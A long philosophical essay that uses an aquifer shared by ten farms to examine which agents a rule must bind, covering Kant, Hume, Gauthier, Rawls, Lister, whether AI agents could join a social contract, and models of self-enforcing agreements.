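Under the all-subjected principle, binding more people means sharing the vote with them. Goodin argues that when a state claims to bind foreigners abroad, they should have a vote at least on the laws concerned. People could therefore be tempted to leave someone unbound to deny him a vote. Nine farmers who wanted to keep a quarrelsome tenth off the water board might exempt him from the pumping limit, even though the limit would work better if it covered him.

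The all-affected principle gives a say to people such as the villagers, but there is little point in binding them, because a rule works by changing the conduct of those who cause the effects. Deciding whom to bind would therefore require an "all-affecting" principle, under which a rule binds everyone whose actions affect the others. Kant's footnote is about people who can influence one another, so it covers those who fall under both principles. Where effects run in both directions, as they do among the ten farms, both principles cover the same people and the difference is easy to miss.

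### When everyone affects everyone

A farmer in Kansas could affect people in Japan by flying there and poisoning a reservoir. If any possible effect is enough, every rule must bind everybody and everybody must have a say in it. The test then can't help us decide whom a particular rule should bind or who should have a say in it.

Restricting the all-affected principle to actual effects makes it circular. Suppose the water board can either cut pumping or pipe in water from a river. A cut would affect the farms and the village, while a pipeline would also affect a town downstream. Whether the town should have a vote then depends on which option the board chooses, which may depend on whether the town has a vote.

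If we gave a vote only to people affected by either option, we could leave out people affected by other possible options, such as a dam or a tax on bread. To be fair to them, we would have to consider every option that might have been on the agenda, which would again mean including everyone. Goodin drew this conclusion in an earlier article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), and accepted in principle that nearly everyone should have a vote on nearly everything.

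The circle matters less when deciding whom to bind. Whether a farm can drain the aquifer depends on its pumps and wells, so we can usually list who needs restraining before anybody votes, though the length of that list remains a problem.

One way to narrow the group of agents who must share norms is to ignore effects that infringe nobody's rights. Robert Nozick writes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that an act cannot be prohibited for leaving others worse off unless it also infringes their rights. For example, a farmer who undersells his neighbour harms him but does not infringe his rights. This helps only if we already know what people's rights are. On Kant's argument, people cannot settle their rights to water until they share an authority, so they would need to know whom to include under it before they could apply Nozick's test.

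It may be better to set a separate threshold for each rule. A law against poisoning reservoirs can bind the farmer in Kansas without putting him under Japanese rules on irrigation. This is close to Kant's arrangement, in which people share a few laws with everyone and many more with their neighbours. The threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, for the reason Huber gives, but when a rule requires little of the people it binds, a mistake about the threshold burdens them very little.

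### What the others may do to someone who refuses

Hobbes leaves the lone dissenter in a condition of war, where the others may destroy him or ignore him. Kant gives him a choice between joining and leaving. The tenth farmer would have to accept the shares that the common authority sets or sell up, even if he were harmless. To leave, he also needs somewhere to go, and on a crowded globe he would have new neighbours who may demand the same thing.

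Kant is gentler with states. Huber notes that, for Kant, an established state has its own moral personality, which it would lose if a larger coercive body absorbed it. Huber also discusses Lea Ypi, who argues that a state's claim to its territory is only provisional and depends on the state working towards a global authority. She still holds that other states may invite it to join them but may not force it. Huber complains that she does not say how much effort is enough.

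He also shows why the gentler treatment is awkward for a Kantian. Suppose A and B found a state and claim a mountain range where C likes to climb. Without having been asked, C must now obey their laws whenever she climbs there, and she can no longer found a political community of her own on that land. By step 4 of Kant's argument, A and B have no more authority to impose this on C than one farmer has to impose a division of the well on another. Huber thinks none of the Kantian defences of territorial states solves this problem.

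Nozick would let someone who refuses to join stay where he is. He imagines people in a state of nature who pay private associations to protect their rights, until one association dominates each area. A few people, whom he calls independents, do not join and keep enforcing their own rights. The association may forbid them to use methods against its clients that it considers too risky, but it must compensate them for the disadvantage. Suppose an independent could have collected a debt from a client by himself at no cost, but going through the association's court costs him $300. The association owes him $300, provided he took reasonable steps to limit the loss. The prohibition covers only his dealings with clients, so two independents can still settle their quarrels themselves.

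In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that fear is a reason to prohibit some harmful acts rather than allow them as long as victims are compensated afterwards. He imagines a man who hears that someone may break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if he does. Even if $2,000 fully covers the injury, the man will spend the month afraid. So will many others whose arms nobody ends up breaking, and no one will compensate them for their fear. The man would not be afraid of someone borrowing his car and paying him for the inconvenience, so fear gives no reason to prohibit that. Nozick took from Kant the principle that people are ends in themselves, but this part of his case for prohibition is much closer to Hobbes.

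Varden objects that a right is hardly inviolable if others may set it aside in exchange for compensation. She imagines an independent called Jo Locke, who knows more about rights and fair procedure than anybody in the association. The association may still force Jo to use its inferior courts, and Varden thinks this subjects Jo to the private will of a stronger party. The problem is worse if Jo belongs to a group that those courts discriminate against. The association cannot offer its own clients much assurance either, because as a private company it may pursue its own interests at their expense, and a second company hired to monitor it would also need monitoring.

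Kant would also compel Jo Locke to join, but on Varden's reading Jo would be joining a public authority, which represents everyone and has no private interests. How much this difference matters to Jo depends on how closely the actual state resembles such an authority.

Waldron asks much less of people who live elsewhere. If a rule divides a fund equally between two people, for example, both must keep to their halves and, when they disagree about what counts as half, accept the ruling of whoever administers the division. Everyone else need only refrain from undermining the arrangement.

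Waldron illustrates this with the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship that French agents bombed in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing one man. The bombing would have been wrong even if New Zealand had no laws. But afterwards French officials were unhelpful to the New Zealand police, and their government got others to put economic pressure on New Zealand to release the convicted agents. The officials had never agreed to obey New Zealand's courts, and had probably gained nothing from them. If obstructing those courts was still wrong, he argues, it must be because everyone everywhere has a duty not to undermine just institutions.

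Waldron's outsiders are therefore exempt from the narrow rule but bound by a second, very wide rule that the narrow one can depend on. A pumping limit may bind only ten farms, but the rule against smashing their water meters has to bind anyone who can get at the meters. Waldron allows one possible exception, for outsiders whose claims the narrow rule leaves out. If a Bangladeshi interferes with a rich country's welfare system to bring about a just worldwide one, perhaps nobody in the rich country is entitled to complain.

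He is no more lenient than Kant towards a refuser who lives among the others. The tenth farmer has claims to the same water, so he is an insider even if he refuses to join. He must obey a water board that is just, effective and legitimate. The board is effective only if enough others support it, and the farmer must be assured of this before he is bound. It is legitimate only if there is a good reason to recognise it over any rival, such as that most of the farmers support it or that it is already in charge.

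A. John Simmons objected to this kind of view with the story of an institute in Montana that helps philosophers, treats them all fairly, and one day writes to him demanding dues. Simmons argues that surely he need not pay, and Waldron agrees, because justice does not require anyone to provide special help for philosophers. But Waldron thinks we might well owe the institute money if it housed the homeless justly and effectively and had no rivals.

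Pomona College's *Obey the Just States?*, a set of lecture notes on the article, suggests that Simmons could still call the argument circular, because states write the principles that cover only their own citizens and then claim obedience because they administer those principles. This seems a fair complaint about a rule such as one vote for each citizen, since the state decides who is a citizen. It has less force against a rule about groundwater, since no water board decided how far the groundwater naturally extends.

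### Peoples without a state

Kant's demand that a neighbour join or leave looks most objectionable when the neighbour was there first. A colonist who landed beside a people with no state could tell them that they were in a state of nature, that their lawlessness wronged him, and that they must join his colony or move away.

Kant rejected this. Massimi quotes his condemnation of Europeans who counted the native inhabitants of other continents "as nothing". He held that newcomers could settle on another people's land only by contract, and without exploiting the inhabitants' ignorance of what they were giving up. His theory gives him one argument for this position, since section 42 applies to people who are *unavoidably* side by side, and the colonist could have stayed at home. But the colonist's grandchildren, born in the colony, may have nowhere else to go, in which case section 42 would apply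 to them.

Anna Stilz, whose view Huber sets out, sees a deeper problem, which is that if property exists only where institutions define it, a Kantian will struggle to explain why it is wrong to drive nomads off their homeland. She therefore adds a right of occupancy, which people can have without a state. It allows them to live in a place, use it and not be removed. They have this right if they live there or once did, their relationships and projects depend on living there, and their connection to the place arose through no fault of their own.

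Huber finds the occupancy right plausible but doubts that it leads to a right to govern. Several people can have occupancy rights over the same land, whereas a government claims exclusive control of it. For occupancy to support a right to govern, Stilz requires that the occupants have a recent history of sharing a state and be able to sustain one now. Estonians meet this condition, so she can say that Russia would have no right to Estonia if it took the country back, however effectively it governed. A people that has never had a state does not meet the condition. Stilz's occupancy right would protect them from having to leave their land, but would give them much less protection against being made to join a state.

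The colonist's argument also assumes that the people he met had no law. This was false of the Haudenosaunee, among others, and the colonist stood to gain from assuming it. Kant's footnote requires only that people belong to *some* civil constitution, and a people with its own councils and customs may already have one. Such a people and the newcomers still lack a common authority. Kant's argument obliges them to create one, but gives no reason why the older society should join the colony rather than the other way round.

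## Arguments from mutual benefit, and the agents they leave out

Kant would require the colonist and the people he landed among to create a common law even if neither side expected to gain from it. David Hume thought that people have rules of justice, by which he mainly meant rules about property and promises, only because the rules are useful. On his view, the rules cover everyone with whom it is useful to have them, and nobody else.

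### Justice that grows with trade

In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that property rules depend on their usefulness by imagining conditions in which they would be pointless. If nature gave everyone more than they could use, nobody would bother to divide it up. After a shipwreck or during a famine, respecting property would only lead to more deaths, so people may take what they need to survive. Where land is plentiful and water is scarce, people may have property in water but not in land. By the same reasoning, ten farms over an aquifer that refilled as fast as they could pump would not need a limit on pumping.

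He also imagines a good man who falls among ruffians, far from any law. The man's respect for property would no longer help him or anyone else, so he may arm himself with whatever sword he can seize. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, finds two excuses in this example. Keeping the rules when no one else does might ruin the man, or it might merely achieve nothing. One excuse can easily apply without the other. A farm that cuts its pumping while the other nine pump freely loses money but still helps its neighbours. A single villager who turns up to fight an invading army, by contrast, achieves nothing.

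Hume thinks the scope of justice grows in stages. A family needs rules to live together, but at first these rules cover only its members. When several families form a society, the rules extend to everyone in it, but no further. If several societies then start to deal with one another "for mutual convenience and advantage", the rules extend across those societies too. He believes history supports this account.

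Kant required only that people be able to influence one another, while Hume also required that societies have something to gain from each other. A town that empties its sewage into a river influences the town downstream. But if the downstream town has nothing to sell and no way to retaliate, the upstream town gains nothing by accepting a rule against dumping sewage.

Hume applies this thought to an imagined species of rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thinks that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not be bound by justice in dealing with them, and that they could not own anything we wanted. He says this is plainly our situation with animals.

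According to Hume, Europeans were tempted to imagine that they stood in the same position towards American Indians, and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording suggests that they were wrong, but by his own test their mistake about justice was to misjudge how much resistance they would meet. If the Indians really had been helpless, the Europeans would have been inhumane but not unjust. Hume reasons about women in much the same way. He writes that men together are strong enough to keep women in slavery in every country, but that women commonly break up this "confederacy" through charm and social skill. Their place within the rules of justice therefore depends on their influence over men.

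### Agreements among people who can partly read each other

David Gauthier gave the argument from mutual benefit a more exact form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises him as arguing that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because this brings the best results we can practically get from dealing with them. Once we have the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

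Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out the calculation behind this. Gauthier compares a "constrained maximiser", or *complier*, with a "straightforward maximiser", or *exploiter*. A complier keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them, and otherwise looks after herself. An exploiter does whatever benefits him most given what the others do, so he will break an agreement that they are keeping. Exploiters would do well if nobody could judge anyone else's disposition, but badly if everyone could do so perfectly, because nobody would make agreements with them. Gauthier thinks real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

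Suppose exploiting a complier is worth 1, cooperating is worth 2/3, making no agreement is worth 1/3, and falling victim to an exploiter is worth 0. Let r be the share of people who are compliers. Let p be the chance that two compliers who meet will recognise each other, and q the chance that an exploiter who meets a complier will fool her.

- A complier gets 1/3 without an agreement. She gains another 1/3 if she meets a complier and they recognise each other, which has a chance of rp. She loses 1/3 if she meets an exploiter who fools her, which has a chance of (1 − r)q. On average she gets 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.
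- An exploiter also gets 1/3 without an agreement. He gains another 2/3 if he meets a complier and fools her, which has a chance of rq. On average he gets 1/3 + 2rq/3.

The complier does better if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. Moving the q terms to one side gives rp > (r + 1)q, and dividing both sides by rq gives Gauthier's condition for these payoffs:

p/q > (r + 1)/r

| Share of compliers (r) | p/q must exceed | If p is 0.9, q must be below about |
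|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.43 |

If compliers recognise each other 60 per cent of the time and exploiters fool them 20 per cent of the time, p/q is 3. When half the population complies, compliers and exploiters both average 0.40. When only a tenth complies, exploiters average 0.35 and compliers 0.29, less than the 0.33 they would get by making no agreements.

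The condition also sets a minimum share of compliers. If p is six times q, agents do better by complying once more than a fifth of the population complies. If p is only twice q, they never do, even if almost everybody complies. Such a rule can therefore work while binding only a minority, but that minority has to be good at spotting exploiters, and the first few compliers have to be extremely good at it.

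Human societies may be able to start from a higher base. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, notes that people with strongly Machiavellian personalities are more likely to play selfishly in trust games, but that no known human community consists mainly of selfish players. This is only indirect evidence about r, because someone might be generous in a game and still cheat on a contract.

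Exploiters also have reason to disguise themselves, which would make compliers more likely to be exploited. Esmaeili reports that Gauthier thinks compliers must develop their ability to detect insincerity if they want to benefit from cooperating. He also thinks they should refuse unfair terms, since others will offer very little to anyone known to accept any deal that leaves her even slightly better off.

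Gauthier's compliers protect themselves by refusing to deal with people they recognise as exploiters. Like Hobbes's reply to the Foole, this defence relies on exclusion, so it gives them little protection when they share a resource, such as groundwater, that they cannot stop others from using.

### Having a disposition and acting on it

Parfit (2001) accepts that having a disposition may be in our interests, and that it may be rational to give ourselves that disposition, but denies that acting on it must then be rational. Suppose a farmer could take a pill that would make him wreck the shared pump, on which he also depends, whenever anyone exceeded their water quota. His neighbours would know this and would probably keep to their quotas, so taking the pill might be sensible. But if someone exceeds their quota anyway, wrecking the pump would leave the farmer without water, and his good reasons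 for taking the pill hardly make wrecking it sensible.

Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning applies only when one rational person enters a population of simple rule-followers, not when several rational people choose at once. In the calculation above, r stays fixed while one person decides. If everyone else is deciding too, each person has to predict r first.

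A later model, in *Translucent Players* (2016), avoids Parfit's objection by changing what other people can detect. A player in this model thinks that others may learn of her decision to cheat in time to respond. Suppose that cooperating lowers her payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. She believes that the other will cooperate with probability β, and that if she decides to cheat, there is a probability α that the other will find out and cheat as well. She expects βb − c if she cooperates and (1 − α)βb if she cheats, so she does better to cooperate if αβb is greater than c.

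Suppose cooperating has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, and the chance of a leak is even. If she thinks the other party is 80 per cent likely to cooperate, she should cooperate too, because her expected loss from cheating is 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than the cost of 1. At 60 per cent, the expected loss is 0.9, so she should cheat. She never has to act against her own interest, because she cooperates only when she expects to do better by it than by cheating. In this model, she has no reason to keep an agreement once the other party has performed and can no longer respond, which is the case that interested Hobbes's Foole.

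### Three readings of Rawls

The people who comply with norms in Gauthier's theory care only about what they themselves get. Rawls also described society as "a cooperative venture for mutual advantage", but Lister reports Samuel Freeman's view that Rawls always meant advantage compared with a fair starting point. On that view, strong people cannot claim better terms merely because they could manage without the others, but who belongs to the venture is still an open question.

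Rawls applied his principles to society's basic structure, and Abizadeh finds three accounts of that structure in his work. It may consist of the institutions that regulate cooperation, those that deeply affect people's chances in life, or those that coerce them. In the aquifer example, these accounts cover different people. The farms that trade water with each other are cooperating. The villagers do not trade with them, but the farms' pumping affects their lives. A landless traveller whom an armed guard turns away from the only well is coerced, even if he would have taken just a cupful.

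Rawls thought that many separately fair deals could add up to unfair conditions without anybody cheating. For example, farmers might sell their water rights one at a time, each at a fair price, until one family owned nearly all of them and everyone else had to accept its terms. Rawls thought only institutions could keep correcting this. On this reading, institutions are only a means to justice, so Abizadeh concludes that justice extends to everyone who interacts, whether or not they share institutions. In his view, trade alone is enough interaction, and trade is worldwide. If just world institutions are impossible, people should still pursue justice by other means as far as they can.

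Freeman replies that distributive justice presupposes social cooperation, which needs shared political institutions, and the world as a whole has none of the right kind. Treaties and trade bodies exist, but no political system generates and regulates them as a state regulates property. Abizadeh answers that Rawls built fairness into his idea of cooperation. If such cooperation had to exist before anyone could demand justice, people who dealt with each other on unfair terms could not demand it, and slaves, who are forced to contribute and gain nothing, would have no claim on their masters.

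Abizadeh thinks the pervasive impact reading gives the weakest case for limiting justice to one country, because anyone making that case has to show that no country's institutions deeply affect people abroad. He imagines two societies that exchange no goods, money or people, one of which poisons the other's lakes. On the impact reading, they may owe each other justice even though they have never cooperated.

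Michael Blake argues that a state limits its citizens' autonomy when it coerces them, and can justify this only if it cares how they fare compared with one another. He thinks it does not owe foreigners this concern because it does not coerce them. Abizadeh objects that states use force against foreigners at their borders all the time, and that people sell everything they own and risk their lives to get across.

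Blake's best reply is that different kinds of coercion need different justifications. The laws of property and contract determine who gets what, so the state must justify them by looking at people's shares, but it might justify a border in some other way. Abizadeh answers that a border also determines who gets what. This is convincing in the case of a labourer who would earn ten times as much on the other side. But even if the state owes him a justification, it might be able to give one by admitting him or helping his country, without treating him as a fellow citizen with a claim to an equal share.

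Thomas Nagel adds the condition that the state must coerce people in their own name. A state asks its citizens to accept its laws as theirs, but it enforces its immigration rules against foreigners without asking for their acceptance. Abizadeh calls this condition perverse, since a tyrant could escape the demands of justice by ruling through force without claiming to act for his subjects. Nagel denies that the condition would excuse colonial rule, because colonial governments expected their subjects to uphold the laws and claimed to serve their interests. That may be true of many colonies, but Abizadeh's objection still applies to any ruler who makes no such claim.

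Lister's defence of treating foreigners differently is better because it accepts most of Abizadeh's argument. He agrees that duties of justice are worldwide, but holds that only the duty to help build just institutions is unconditional. The duty to share equally begins when people have reasonable assurance that others would do the same. A rich country cannot use the selfishness of other rich countries as an excuse, because its duty depends on whether poorer countries would share if their positions were reversed. The tenth farmer could likewise have a duty to help set up a water board before he had any duty to keep to a quota.

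### Who can hurt, and who can follow a rule

Arguments from mutual benefit need agents who can affect one another and can keep an agreement. An agent may lack either capacity, or both.

| | Can follow a rule | Cannot follow a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can seriously harm the others | Neighbouring farmers, states | A wolf, a small child with matches |
| Cannot seriously harm the others | Hume's weak creatures, future people | A hen, a newborn baby |

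Hume's weak creatures could follow a rule, but the strong gain nothing by offering them one. The strong can leave them unbound without damaging the rules they make among themselves, because the creatures have no power to upset those rules. This harms the creatures, since their only protection is other people's kindness.

A wolf can cause disruption, but a rule addressed to it would be useless, for the reason Hobbes gave about beasts and children. People usually build a fence or make a rule for somebody else instead. A law about dangerous dogs, for example, binds their owners, and works only as well as the owners can control the dogs. Where an animal has no owner, people can only defend themselves.

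If we ask only which agents a rule must bind in order to work, we can ignore the weak. This is a serious objection to relying on that question alone. The ten farms could keep a stable agreement to fill their aquifer by draining a pond that a hundred villagers depend on, as long as the villagers could do nothing about it.

Bound agents need a motive to adopt a rule that protects the weak. Some care about the people it protects, as parents care about their children. Others may fear those who defend the weak, such as a court or an armed relative. Insurance is another motive, since anyone may become disabled. A purely selfish farmer might therefore support a rule that protects disabled people, though he has no such reason to support one that protects hens.

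The weak can also become strong. A hundred labourers who cannot frighten a landowner separately may do so once they form a union. On Hume's account, the rules of justice would then have to cover them, though neither their needs nor their conduct had changed. This account plausibly describes how excluded groups have often gained rights, but it implies that they deserved those rights only once they had power, whereas most of us think the landowner was already treating the labourers unjustly.

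### People who do not yet exist

Future people may be the largest group in a weak bargaining position. We can empty an aquifer that took 10,000 years to fill, and the people who would have drunk from it in 2300 cannot fine us, refuse to trade with us or drain our water in return.

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. But he pointed out that generations overlap. A farmer of 60 deals with farmers of 30, who will later deal with people not yet born. If the younger farmers refuse to cooperate with anyone who leaves them a ruined aquifer, the older ones have a reason to conserve it, and the younger ones will later face the same pressure from the next generation.

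The argument from overlap works best for damage that shows up quickly. Suppose a pesticide takes 150 years to seep down to the water. No farmer who uses it will meet anyone who drinks it, and none of the farmers he does meet will suffer from it. Those farmers could still object on behalf of their great-grandchildren, but they would do so out of affection, not because they expected to gain. The argument therefore protects distant generations only if each generation cares about the ones after it, and then the protection comes mostly from affection rather than mutual benefit.

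### Unable and unwilling

Allen Buchanan argued against this approach in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). Lister reports that Buchanan used "justice as self-interested reciprocity" to mean the view that justice is a bargain between self-interested people of roughly equal power, and concluded that this view leaves only charity for people who cannot contribute to cooperation. In Buchanan's alternative, people have claims because of their own characteristics, including their needs, whether or not they can help or hurt anyone.

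Buchanan's case is strong against Hume and Gauthier. It is further supported by how often people's ability to contribute depends on what others have arranged. A farmer who uses a wheelchair can manage an irrigation system if its controls are at waist height, but not if they are at the top of a ladder. If only contributors had claims on the group, the system's designers could deprive her of her claims by putting the controls out of her reach.

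Lister defends reciprocity by changing its purpose. He thinks the demanding duty to share fairly exists so that people can recognise each other as equals, and that this recognition must be mutual. Someone who refuses to do his part when he could is failing to treat the others as equals, but someone who is unable to do it shows them no disrespect. The duty to share therefore depends on assurance that those who can reciprocate will, and a severely disabled person has the same claim to a share as anybody else. Society must also provide the services disabled people need to take part without depending on anyone's favour.

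On this view, many duties do not depend on reciprocity. We may not torture a captured torturer for some small benefit, even if he would have tortured us, and we must save a drowning man if we can easily do so, even if he would have let us drown. Lister thinks these duties differ from fair sharing because they concern how someone fares in absolute terms, not relative to others. So if the farms' pumping leaves the villagers without drinking water, the farmers cannot justify it by saying that the villagers have nothing to offer in return.

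Lister's account could cover future people more easily than Gauthier's does. Future people cannot reciprocate now only because they do not exist yet, and Lister suggests that justice may extend to those who will later develop a sense of justice. However, he makes this suggestion when discussing animals and people with severe mental disabilities, and he does not work out whether it applies to people who are not yet alive.

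Lister accepts that we do not owe justice to beings who could never have any sense of it, which would include many animals. Pointless cruelty to them would still be wrong, but as a breach of humanity rather than of justice, which is almost exactly Hume's view. Lister is content with this result because he thinks that extending justice to everyone would make it less demanding. Buchanan's alternative can include hens, since hens have needs, but it then requires some other way to decide how much they can claim.

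In practice, it is hard to tell unable agents from unwilling ones. A farmer who says he cannot afford a more efficient pump may be sincere or pretending. Rawls held that a capacity for a sense of justice was enough to give someone a claim to justice, but declined to say that it was necessary. He thought that even if it were, withholding justice from people because they lack this capacity would put just institutions at too great a risk.

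### Parties that have no feelings

Railton argues that artificial agents could be parties to a social contract. Such an agent would have to be able to

- predict and evaluate the results of different courses of action,
- assess benefits and harms to itself and to others,
- make commitments, and
- regulate its own behaviour accordingly.

He thinks none of this requires emotions or conscious experience. Loyalty and guilt make it much easier for humans to live by shared norms, but he sees no reason why an agent without them could not keep to terms it had negotiated. He compares these agents to companies and governments, which have no feelings or single consciousness but pursue their own goals, sign contracts and mostly keep them. People already know something about dealing with such institutions, though he calls this a work in progress.

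The comparison is useful but slightly overstates how much the machines resemble companies. Unlike a program that controls a farm's pumps, a company acts through people, who may feel guilty or fear prison, and owns property that a court can seize. The farmer who owned the program would pay any fine for overpumping, and the fine would change the program's behaviour only if he changed the program or had designed it to avoid losses to him. For now, a rule about such pumps may have to bind their owners, as laws about dogs do.

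In *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, Kiener doubts that the central ideas of a social contract carry over to AI systems. The parties to a contract have interests, and Jeff McMahan objected from the audience that satisfying an interest normally makes someone's life go better, which cannot happen to a system without wellbeing. Railton conceded the difference but maintained that such systems have genuine interests, in the sense that events can advance or hinder the objectives they were designed to pursue. Kiener adds that a friend who fails to help you move house betrays your trust, whereas you merely rely on a computer, so its breakdown only disappoints you. Railton agrees that AI systems are not yet morally accountable to anyone.

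How much these doubts matter depends on what the contract is supposed to do. Gauthier's condition requires only payoffs, a disposition to comply and some way for others to recognise that disposition. The parties don't have to be capable of feeling betrayed, and an objective written by a programmer would do as well as an interest. But if the contract is also supposed to show what we owe the other party, it matters whether anything can go well or badly for that party. A pump controller might be a useful party to a water agreement and still have no more claim to fair treatment than a thermostat. A hen is in the reverse position, since it can suffer but cannot agree to anything.

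Lister's version of reciprocity would be harder for an artificial agent to satisfy, because its purpose is for people to recognise one another as equals. An agent that kept a promise only because it calculated that doing so would serve its objectives would give the others assurance without recognising them as equals. Many people in business keep their promises for the same reason, and their contracts are still binding.

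The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield asks what an agent must be able to do to follow norms. In *What Is Law?* (2012), she and Barry Weingast describe a legal order in which an institution classifies conduct as acceptable or not, and ordinary people do much of the punishing, for example by refusing to trade with an offender. Punishing someone requires giving something up and works only if enough others join in, so each person needs to know how the others will classify what the offender did. On this account, an agent that follows norms must be able to predict how the community would judge an action, including one that nobody has tried before.

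A program with a fixed quota in its code does not have this ability. Suppose that in a dry summer the farmers start to treat filling a swimming pool as cheating, even when a farm is well within its quota. The program would fill the pool, and nobody would then lend its owner a tractor. To avoid this, the program would have to learn the new norm as a newcomer to the district would, by noticing what the neighbours complained about and which complaints the others supported.

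## Mathematical models of how many agents must be bound

Gauthier's condition gives the share of compliers a population needs when people can refuse to deal with anyone they distrust. The ten farms cannot refuse to share their aquifer, so to find how many of them a rule must bind, we have to return to what each farm gains and loses when only some of them limit their pumping.

### Four farms out of ten

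Let k be the number of bound farms, and suppose that all outsiders pump freely. Each farm that holds back benefits every farm by $1,000 a season, and holding back costs a farm $3,500. Compared with having no rule, a bound farm gains k − 3.5 thousand dollars a season and an outsider gains k thousand.

| Farms bound (k) | Gain to each bound farm | Gain to each outsider | Gain to all ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
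| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | none left | 65 |

If a rule binds only three of the ten farms, those three are worse off than with no rule, but if it binds four, those four are better off. The four would gain more if the other six joined, but they benefit even if none do.

Now suppose that farms can join or leave as they please, and that members keep to the limit only while it is profitable for them. Economists call a group *self-enforcing* if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A group of four is self-enforcing. If one member leaves, the other three would lose money by keeping to the limit, so they abandon it and the leaver's gain drops from 0.5 to nothing. If an outsider joins the four, his gain falls from 4 to 1.5.

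In a group of five, a member who leaves gains 4 instead of 1.5, because the remaining four keep holding back. Members of any larger group also benefit from leaving, since they save 3.5 and lose only 1. A group of three would attract a fourth member. Four is therefore the only self-enforcing size, leaving aside groups of one or two that never hold back. A group of four produces 40 per cent of the possible gain, and the six outsiders collect nearly all of it. Every farmer would rather be an outsider, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which four have to join.

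No third party can enforce a treaty between countries that share a sea or an atmosphere. Barrett (1994) studied such treaties with two models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In one, the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of the other countries all depend on one another. In the other, the countries deal with each other indefinitely and can punish cheats, but only with punishments they would not later want to renegotiate away. In both models, treaties do little good when many countries share the resource.

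The aquifer example shows one way this can happen. If there were 100 farms, and each still gained $1,000 from every farm that held back, the self-enforcing number would still be four. Those four would be 4 per cent of the farms and would produce 4 per cent of the possible gain. The comparison with Barrett is rough, because a farm in the example either holds back or doesn't, whereas a treaty can also vary how much each member must do.

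Barrett's result is compatible with the large number of environmental treaties that states have signed, since countries can easily sign a treaty that requires little more than they would have done anyway. A text from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, cites a count Barrett published in 1991 of more than 140 such treaties, excluding those between only two countries.

### When outsiders undo the restraint

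So far, the outsiders have pumped the same amount whatever the bound farms did. In practice they might pump more. A higher water table makes water cheaper to lift, and if the bound farms grow less, crop prices may rise. *Leakage* is the part of the restraint shown by bound agents that outsiders undo by doing more of what the rule limits. If L is that share, k bound farms save only as much water as k(1 − L) farms would save without leakage. Each of them gains

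k(1 − L) − 3.5

as long as there is at least one outsider. Once all ten are bound, nobody is left to undo anything, and each gains 6.5 as before.

| Leakage (L) | Fewest farms that gain from being bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 10 |

At a leakage of 0.5, seven bound farms exactly break even, so the rule must bind at least eight for them to gain. At 0.7, ten bound farms gain 6.5 each but nine lose 0.8 each, so exempting a single farm makes the rule a loss for the rest. The same is true at any leakage above about 0.61. Only measurement can show whether leakage gets that high in real markets.

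The formula assumes that the farms are identical, that each restrains its pumping fully or not at all, and that the tenth farm's restraint helps as much as the first's. It also assumes that bound farms never cheat and that nobody has to pay for meters. In the formula, one outsider can also undo the same share of the restraint as six could. With nine farms bound and a leakage of 0.5, the tenth would have to pump four and a half farms' worth of extra water, and it may not have enough wells to do so. If each outsider instead undid a tenth of the restraint, binding six farms would be enough, though each of the six would gain only $100.

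The formula also ignores what outsiders earn from leakage. This does not affect whether the bound farms gain, but it matters a lot for whether an outsider will join. By the formula, the same lone outsider gains 4.5 from the higher water table and would gain 6.5 by joining, but this leaves out what he earns from the extra water he pumps. If that water earns him as much as the others lost by leaving it in the ground, it is worth 15.75 to him, and he will stay out.

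### Paying or punishing the fifth farmer

If leakage is negligible, a fifth farmer who joins the four loses 2.5, while the other nine farms gain a total of 9. They could pay him 0.3 each, which would give him 2.7 and leave all ten better off. But each of the nine would prefer the other eight to pay. The payments are a shared good too, so they may need a separate rule that also binds farmers who are exempt from the pumping limit.

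The members could penalise outsiders instead. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, and considers trade restrictions as a way to do so. Suppose each bound farm refuses to lend machinery to outsiders, and each refusal costs an outsider $500 a season. Staying out saves a farm $2,500, so outsiders want to join once more than five farms are bound. A rule that binds six farms will then bring in the other four. If each refusal cost only $200, even nine refusals would cost an outsider just $1,800, and nobody would join.

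This leaves out how the refusals hurt the members, who may depend on borrowing from the same neighbours. Barrett similarly worries that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

### Levees and sirens

The level of the aquifer depends on how much water everyone uses in total, so water saved on one farm has the same effect as water saved on another. Economists traditionally assumed that all shared goods worked like this. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under a *weakest-link* rule, everybody gets the smallest amount that anyone provides, and under a *best-shot* rule, everybody gets the largest.

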